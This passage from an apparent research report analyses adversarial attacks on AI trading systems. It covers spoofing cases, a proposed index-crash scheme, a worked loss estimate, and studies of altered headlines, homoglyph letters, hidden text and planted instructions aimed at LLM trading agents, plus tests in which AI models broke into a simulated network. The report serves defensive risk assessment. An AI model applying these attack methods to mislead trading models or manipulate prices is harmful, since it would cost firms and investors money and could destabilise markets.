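This conflict is much sharper than the one Goldblum and colleagues found, probably because their attacker only had to reduce the size of the orders, while this one had to get past a trained detector. Wang and Wellman add that a cleverer alteration might keep more of the effect. The results are also a warning for supervisors, because each detector missed almost every attack designed to get past it until the researchers retrained it on labelled examples. They used simulated orders because too few real ones have been identified as manipulation to train on.

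### Spoofing and the law

The false orders in that simulation are a form of spoofing. Goldblum and colleagues cite the US ban on spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which covers futures and other derivatives. In recent cases involving shares, the SEC has relied on older laws against fraud and manipulation.

Those laws may cover more than spoofing. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids a series of trades that raises or lowers a price in order to induce others to buy or sell. An attacker who buys shares so that a firm's model will make the firm buy too would probably violate it, even without cancelling any orders. The legal status of the waiting orders in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment is less clear, because the simulated attacker leaves them in the book. A prosecutor would have to look at what the trader meant to do with them.

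Intent can be hard to prove when a program chose the orders, but some authorities do not require direct proof. Mondaq's *No Oasis For “direct Electronic Access” Clients* describes a decision by Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal against a day-trading firm accused of 643 instances of spoofing. The tribunal relied entirely on circumstantial evidence and held that it was enough if the trader ought to have known the orders were manipulative.

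### What surveillance has caught

US regulators can trace orders across markets through the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database must record each order's creation, routing, changes, and cancellation or execution (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing*, 2026). An attacker therefore leaves a record even if nobody fills the order.

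The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls the consolidated audit trail the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. But the SEC has allowed the exchanges to remove customers' names and addresses to protect their privacy, so investigators also have to use other sources, including an older system for requesting data from brokers. The audit trail's annual budget had exceeded $248 million by 2025, compared with an original estimate of about $56 million, and the SEC is reviewing the whole system.

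Recent cases show that spoofing still works and that investigators find it, though often late. In the SEC's June 2026 case, a California trader manipulated more than 150 thinly traded foreign shares listed in the United States between October 2021 and November 2024. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case covering more than 3,000 instances and about $1.3 million in proceeds, or roughly $430 per instance.

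Sullivan & Cromwell explain that he chose such shares because, with few buyers and sellers, even a small order makes up a large part of the visible supply or demand and can move the best price. On two days in January 2023, his trading allegedly accounted for all of the volume in one security. This is the reverse of what Goldblum and colleagues found with Nvidia, since thin trading makes fine adjustments difficult but crude price moves easy.

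The same case provides real-world evidence that staying hidden conflicts with succeeding. Investigators found notes in which the trader accepted lower gains to be less visible.

In the SEC's August 2026 case, a trader allegedly gained about $1.1 million from spoofing over four years. One broker warned him to stop and later closed his account, but he continued through others. Brokers can thus spot suspicious orders long before a regulator brings charges, but each broker can only stop orders placed through it. The trader settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to repay the gains with interest and pay a penalty of about $335,000.

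In April 2026, the SEC accused another trader of manipulating hundreds of stocks on more than a thousand occasions and gaining over $5 million. The alleged conduct began in May 2021, almost five years before the charges. Spoofing also occurs in some of the busiest markets. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) covers a settlement over futures on US Treasury bonds.

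These cases include only manipulators who were caught, so they don't show how many escape. Counts of enforcement actions don't help much either. According to Traders Magazine's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026), the operator of the main American futures exchanges issued far fewer notices for disruptive trading in 2025, but that could mean fewer offences, less enforcement or better hiding.

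*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks (2025)* reviews two attempts by economists to identify suspicious orders. A 2013 study applied fixed thresholds to the behaviour of anonymous traders. A 2022 study modelled how an imbalance between buy and sell orders moves the price, calculated a spoofer's best strategy and used it to look for suspicious behaviour. The paper criticises the 2022 model for ignoring earlier orders and assuming that spoofers behave optimally. The assumption of optimal behaviour matters here because an attacker who targets a forecasting model has a different goal from one who wants to move the price directly, and so may place different orders.

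The order record discourages attackers who fear prosecution and helps investigators afterwards, but a case brought years later doesn't protect the firm under attack, because the false signal has already reached its model. A firm can reduce its exposure by giving less weight to unfilled orders, which cost little to place, and more to completed trades, though it would lose whatever genuine information the unfilled orders contain.

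### The proposal to crash an index

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a well-funded attacker, such as a hostile state, could use small real price changes to crash a whole market. The attacker would trade a few shares so that forecasting models predict a steep fall in an index such as the Nasdaq. Firms would sell on that forecast, causing the predicted fall, which would prompt more selling. The paper contains no experiments of its own, and the evidence is stronger for some steps of the scenario than for others.

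| Step | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a stand-in model of the index on public data | Researchers routinely train such models | How closely it resembles the models firms use |
| 2. Find shares that are cheap enough to move | Spoofing cases show that traders can move thinly traded securities | The cost of holding many shares at chosen prices |
| 3. Find small changes to those shares that make the model predict a crash | Similar attacks have worked on images and electricity data | Any attack of this kind on an index model |
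| 4. Produce the changes by trading | Goldblum and colleagues' simulation, in which nobody reacts | Any trial with reacting traders and several shares |
| 5. Mislead the models that firms really use | Attacks have transferred between models trained on the same data | Transfer to a firm's own model and data |
| 6. Make enough firms sell to lower the index | Argument only | How many firms would act on the forecast, and with how much money |
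| 7. Keep the fall going | Argument only | Whether buyers would return |

The third step is difficult because the shares that cost least to move are usually those of small companies, which have little weight in the index. If these companies make up 1% of the index and the attacker moves each share price by 0.5%, the index moves by 0.005%. Nearly all of the crash would have to come from other firms' selling, so the models would need to treat tiny moves in minor shares as strong evidence of a general fall.

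Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that other shares may move unexpectedly and ruin the plan, but answer that the attacker could adjust it as trading goes on and could keep trying, because the attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose each of the last five steps had an even chance of working. A single attempt would have about a 1 in 32 chance of success, and 22 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. But the attempts may not be independent. If firms' models don't respond to these shares, trying again won't help, and every attempt costs money and adds to the order record.

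The sixth step depends on how similar the firms' models are. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reports the central bank's concern that firms relying on a small number of AI models could adopt similar strategies and trade in the same direction. That makes the step more plausible. However, firms with different time horizons would still react differently to the same forecast, and some strategies buy when prices fall.

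### Whether anyone would notice

Hofweber and colleagues give three reasons why such an attack might go unnoticed. The models' forecasts would come true, so nobody would suspect the models. Several investors could share the trades, so no single investor would look responsible. Hardly anyone is looking for an attack like this.

The first reason holds for a firm's own checks, because a firm that monitors only accuracy would see a success. But the orders would not be hidden. A sudden fall without news would also attract investigators, as the flash crash of 2010 did, and they would look for the trading that came before it.

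Splitting the trades makes the second reason plausible, but the investors would still have to coordinate their trades in the same group of shares. Investigators can look for that coordination in the audit trail, and the spoofing cases show that traders who use several accounts can still be caught. However, those cases involved hundreds or thousands of repetitions, and a single attack would leave far less evidence. A foreign state might also care little about being identified months later.

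Market supervisors can notice trades that push a price toward a target without knowing about adversarial perturbations. But small moves in a few minor shares could easily look like ordinary trading until something dramatic followed.

Arbitrage (trading on price differences between related assets) would give only partial protection. Traders who compare a small company with its competitors might reverse the attacker's price changes before they reached a model. A gap of 0.005% between an index fund and the shares it holds would usually be too small to be worth trading on. If firms later sold the fund heavily, arbitrageurs would buy it and sell the shares, which would spread the fall to the shares instead of stopping it. The fall would stop only if buyers thought prices had become too low.

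Market-wide halts would give those buyers time to act. For most of the session, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts cannot prevent the first 7% of losses and may frighten some investors into selling. But they stop forecasts from automatically triggering sales that lower prices, and they give people time to look for a reason for the fall. Hofweber and colleagues do not analyse the halts and say only that nobody can predict which safeguards would work or how long a fall would last.

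Without a persistent fall, the attack would resemble the 2010 crash, which was costly and alarming but ended within minutes. A lasting depression would require investors to keep believing a forecast with no bad news behind it, and this is the least supported part of the proposal.

Hofweber and colleagues consider an attack on one company's shares easier and more likely. The attacker could bet beforehand that the price would fall, or might want to harm a rival. Such an attack needs no market-wide panic and is more like the spoofing cases, in which traders also moved the prices of individual securities for profit. It still depends on whether real orders would mislead firms' own models and whether the resulting fall would earn more than the manipulation costs, and nobody has measured either.

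## Rating the threat to a particular trading system

To rate the threat, an assessor has to estimate how likely it is that someone can alter the firm's data, and how much damage they could do before anyone noticed. The estimate has seven terms. Access is the chance that an attacker can change the data, and knowledge is the chance that a perturbation built without seeing the firm's model works on it. The next four terms are amounts per trading session, each calculated from the one before: the altered windows that pass the input check, the forecasts that change, the extra trades that remain after position limits, and the money that changes hands. The last term is the time until discovery.

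$$\text{expected yearly loss} = p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{works}} \times L \times T$$

Here L is the firm's loss per session and T is the number of sessions before discovery. The formula assumes at most one attack a year. A firm can measure most of L by replaying its own stored data with changes added, but it has to estimate the two probabilities largely by judgement.

### A worked case with one feed

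Every figure in this case is invented. A firm trades the $100 share with a model that reads 25 one-minute records from a single broker's feed. The model forecasts every 25 minutes, or 15 times a session, and half of its forecasts are "rise". After a "rise", the firm buys 2,000 shares at the ask and sells them at the bid five minutes later. After a "fall", it does nothing. The price moves three cents in the forecast direction on average and the spread costs two cents, so a normal trade earns one cent a share, or $20. A limit on the firm's total holding blocks one purchase in four, which leaves about 5.6 purchases and a profit of $112 a session.

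An attacker who controls the feed shifts the closing prices by two cents in five of the 15 windows. In replays, the input check flags 2% of such windows, so on average 4.9 of the five get through. Without the change, half of those would have produced a "fall" forecast. The change reverses 60% of these, giving about 1.5 false "rise" forecasts. This reversal rate is lower than in Nehemya and colleagues' experiments because this attacker works from a surrogate model. The holding limit reduces the false forecasts to 1.1 extra purchases.

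Each extra purchase loses five cents a share, because the price falls by three cents and the firm still pays the spread. These losses total $110 a session, almost all the normal profit from the stock. The true figure would be a little lower, because the easiest forecasts to reverse are the close calls, and the price falls less after those.

If the firm's purchases do not move the price, the attacker can profit only by selling shares to the firm and buying them back, and can gain no more than the firm loses. Other traders are also waiting to sell at the ask. An attacker who makes one in five of the sales to the firm earns $22 a session before fees.

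How long this lasts depends on what the firm monitors. The share typically moves about 18 cents in five minutes, or $360 on 2,000 shares, so the firm's daily result has a standard deviation of about $850. A shortfall of $110 a day would take about 240 sessions, nearly a trading year, to reach two standard deviations of the cumulative result. By then the firm would have lost about $26,000.

Counting forecasts is much quicker. The attack raises the number of "rise" forecasts from 7.5 a session to about nine. If forecasts are independent, the total excess reaches two standard deviations in about seven sessions, after a loss of $770. A run of "rise" forecasts is normal in a steadily rising market, so the firm would have to compare the count with those from similar sessions. Even so, counting forecasts could prevent most of the loss without any change to the input check.

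If an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining access each year and the perturbation has a 30% chance of working, the expected loss is about $78 a year without the tally and about $2 with it. If the chances are 10% and 100%, the expected loss without the tally rises to $2,600 a year. Nobody can say with confidence which pair of chances is closer to the truth, so the assessor should report the chance of access and the damage after access separately, not only their product.

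The attacker could also alter the data for more shares. With 20 shares whose results are independent, the firm loses $2,200 a session but can detect the shortfall after 12 sessions instead of 240, so the total loss is still about $26,000. Real shares move together, which would delay detection and raise the loss.

If a broker sends the same false data to 1,000 such customers, each customer loses little, but the attacker's gain could in theory reach $22,000 a session. The real gain would be smaller, because orders for up to two million shares could not all fill at the same price. A supervisor might therefore rate this threat higher than any of the customers would.

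### Adding a second feed

Suppose the firm now buys a second feed and withholds a forecast when the two feeds' closing prices disagree too often. In this invented case, the comparison flags 95% of the altered windows.

| Term (all figures invented) | One feed | Two feeds, one altered | Two feeds, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of access in a year | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the perturbation works | 30% | 30% | 30% |
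| Altered windows that pass, per session | 4.9 | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| Forecasts turned into "rise" | 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Extra purchases | 1.1 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Firm's loss per session | $110 | $6 | $110 |
| Attacker's gain per session | $22 | $1 | $22 |
| Sessions before discovery | 7 to 240 | 1 | 7 to 240 |

The time until discovery changes the most. The comparison has about a one in three million chance of missing all five altered windows, so the firm has evidence of the attack on the first day, as long as someone investigates the alarms.

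Adding a second feed does not make the model itself harder to mislead. An attacker who alters both feeds consistently does the same damage as with one, so the second feed helps only by making the attack harder to arrange. Two independent feeds with a 1% risk each would give a joint risk of 0.01%. The table uses 0.1% because both feeds may pass through the same supplier or the same part of the firm's network.

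The attacker may also adapt by altering fewer minutes in each window, so the firm should repeat the replay with sparser changes before relying on the middle column. It should count false alarms too. If the comparison wrongly flags 4.4% of windows in turbulent markets, as in the earlier rough calculation, then for every three turbulent sessions the firm will withhold about two good forecasts.

### Laboratory results and reported incidents

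One report of possible tampering with market data gives an assessor no figures for estimating access. In an article, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, claims that several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025, which suggested that adversaries had subtly altered data inputs and market signals. The article says the details remain confidential, and it doesn't name the institutions or give the size of the changes or the losses.

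The distorted predictions and small arbitrage opportunities that the article describes could also have more ordinary causes, such as a delayed data feed. False prices that repeatedly pushed forecasts in the same direction would point to an attack, but an investigator would need the data each institution received to find them. The article calls the events "poisoning" but doesn't make clear whether it means corrupted training data. Until an institution or a supervisor publishes such details, the claim is a reason to check stored data from that month, but it can't support a probability estimate.

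The same article states that one universal perturbation can fool trading models whether or not the attacker knows them. Nehemya and colleagues showed this in the laboratory, but their result does not by itself explain the March events, because their experiment began with the attacker already in control of the feed and ended at the forecast, before any trade. Treating its success rate as a present danger means assuming every other term in the rating. Even if the perturbation in the worked case reversed every "fall" instead of 60% of them, the firm's loss would rise only from $110 to $184 a session, and the tally of forecasts would expose the attack sooner.

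The warnings from financial authorities that Wang and Saxena cite are about what could happen. In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the SEC 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding among AI trading agents. Both concerns are reasonable, but they aren't about small changes to price data and don't show that anyone has made such changes. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks, and its study of the phishing detector, described earlier, comes from outside finance.

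However, a short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a protocol for reporting their failures. A bank without such a protocol could suffer an attack and record it as ordinary poor performance by the model.

### What a price check leaves open

The opposite mistake is to treat an input check as proof of safety. In the worked case, the check would flag none of the five altered windows in nine sessions out of ten. It also checks only prices, while many trading programs use news as well.

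*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured how much altered headlines could cost a trading program. The program traded ten large American shares once a day, using a price forecast and a language model that matched each headline to a company and scored how positive the headline was. In a simulation of 14 months from February 2024, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% with the price forecast alone.

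In each test, the researchers altered the headlines about one share on one day in ways a human reader would not see. One method replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet. With FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, 99% of these headlines no longer matched the right company. The other method added hidden negative text, which reversed the sentiment score of about 66% of headlines.

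Later papers quote a loss of 17.7 percentage points from this study. The study's summary and *Fake News, Real Crashes* both describe it as a fall in annual returns, but the researchers measured the return over the whole 14 months. The loss came from Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 and was the worst result among thousands of combinations of share, day and method. When the researchers altered the letters in Nvidia headlines one day later, the program's final return rose by 4.6 points. An attacker could not have known in advance which day would do the most harm, so the average losses of 3.7 points for altered letters and 3.2 for hidden text are more useful.

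Even those averages are surprisingly large. Over 14 months of trading ten shares, news added 11.3 points to the program's return, and altering one share's headlines on one day removed about a third of that gain. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed decision shifts money between shares and so affects every later trade. If so, an ordinary missing headline might also change the result by several points. An assessor repeating the test should also delete headlines at random for comparison.

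The altered letters affected some language models much more than others. The average change in return, in either direction, was 4.5 points for FinBERT, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for o3, a reasoning model that often recognised the foreign letters. A filter that converted the letters back stopped this attack in every test and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, but an attacker could look for characters that the filter does not cover.

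An attacker can change a trading agent's decision with a false story in plain language, without using hidden characters. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of attempts, while planted instructions to the model did so in 14%. Two short templates worked on all 15 shares tested. The wording mattered more than the claim. Without a named source or a "breaking" label, the success rate of such a template fell from 100% to zero. The study counts any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, so the attacker didn't necessarily get the desired trade in 62% of attempts.

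Other studies define "success" differently. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, reports success rates of up to 93.4% against models that label financial text as positive or negative. The attack uses the model's gradients to compute an addition to the text, then rewrites it as fluent prose. For trading agents, the paper reports a 53% success rate where accuracy fell from 89% to 36%, so "success" there means the drop in accuracy. An attacker who can only post online does not have the model's gradients. A fluent addition may also change the text's meaning, in which case a different label is not necessarily a mistake.

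Attackers can also make smaller edits to real posts. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an experiment in which researchers changed a word or two when quoting influential tweets. A simulated $10,000 portfolio fell to $3,800 over two years. It would have fallen to $7,000 without the attack, so the altered tweets caused about half of the loss.

On the same seven terms, false news is easier for an attacker than a false price feed in almost every respect. A public account can provide enough access, the attacker needs to know little about the model, and price checks don't apply. Past attacks are also much better documented. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a false report of explosions at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account in April 2013, wiped an estimated $136 billion off the S&P 500 within three minutes.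 Wang and Saxena recall a fake press release in 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. The attacker's main disadvantage is that everyone can read the story, so a denial may follow within minutes, whereas a two-cent price perturbation could last for months.

A firm should measure how much its own trading program relies on news, because not every agent depends heavily on what it reads. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared agents with and without access to real headlines. Access raised the rate at which they sold shares with bad news by only 1.3 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 4.5). Even agents that could not see the news sold such shares more often, apparently because prices had already reacted to it. Past prices would not reflect a fabricated story, so the result does not show that agents would ignore one.

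In *TradeTrap*, for example, one agent returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when the researchers added fake news. This agent did worse with a corrupted news feed than with no news.

Comparing sources helps with news for the same reason it does with prices, and it fails in the same way. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested language models that forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cryptocurrency company would become insolvent. Five fabricated articles raised the forecast probability of "yes" by 21.5 percentage points on average. Restricting articles to a list of permitted publishers removed the effect when the fabricated articles came from obscure sites, but the effect was 21.3 points when the attacker faked the names of permitted publishers.

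Limits on trades can work even when the system fails to detect the altered data. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents whose models sold their whole position after one fake headline, and the market crashed in every run. Adding automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the models prevented the crash. In the rating, such limits reduce the number of extra trades, whichever input the attacker altered.

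### Intruders with AI assistance

The 1% chance of access in the worked case is based on the assumption that few people have the skill to break into a broker's systems and change its data. Recent tests make that assumption less safe. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a route planted by the institute. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

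GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were cheap, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, and that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and that one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no passwords. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so it differs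 from most brokers' networks.

The goal was also much narrower than that of the attack in the worked case, since a run ended when the model recovered an administrator's encoded password. To alter a price feed, an intruder would then have to find the software that sends the prices, change particular records on time in each session, and stay hidden for weeks or months. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test is therefore most relevant to the first step, gaining administrator access, and to brokers whose networks nobody monitors.

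An intruder with that much control also has more profitable options than $22 a session, such as theft or ransom. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, break-ins at brokers will become more common, but few intruders will still use them to attack forecasting models. The main exception is an attacker who wants to damage a firm or a market and does not care about profit.

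AI-assisted intrusion can also change the knowledge term, because someone who breaks into the trading firm itself may be able to copy the model and would then need no surrogate. If the chance of access rises to 5% and the perturbation is certain to work, the expected loss in the worked case rises from $78 to about $1,300 a year. With the tally of forecasts, the expected loss is still only about $39 a year, because the tally works the same way however the attacker got in.

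These probabilities can go out of date within months. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That count covers attacks of every kind, so it gives no rate for brokers or data feeds. Engadget reports that the agency now advises organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated. A trading firm can't secure its broker's network, but it can ask whether the broker follows Haigh's advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and monitor its systems continuously. If the broker can't answer, the firm should assign a higher probability to an attacker gaining access.
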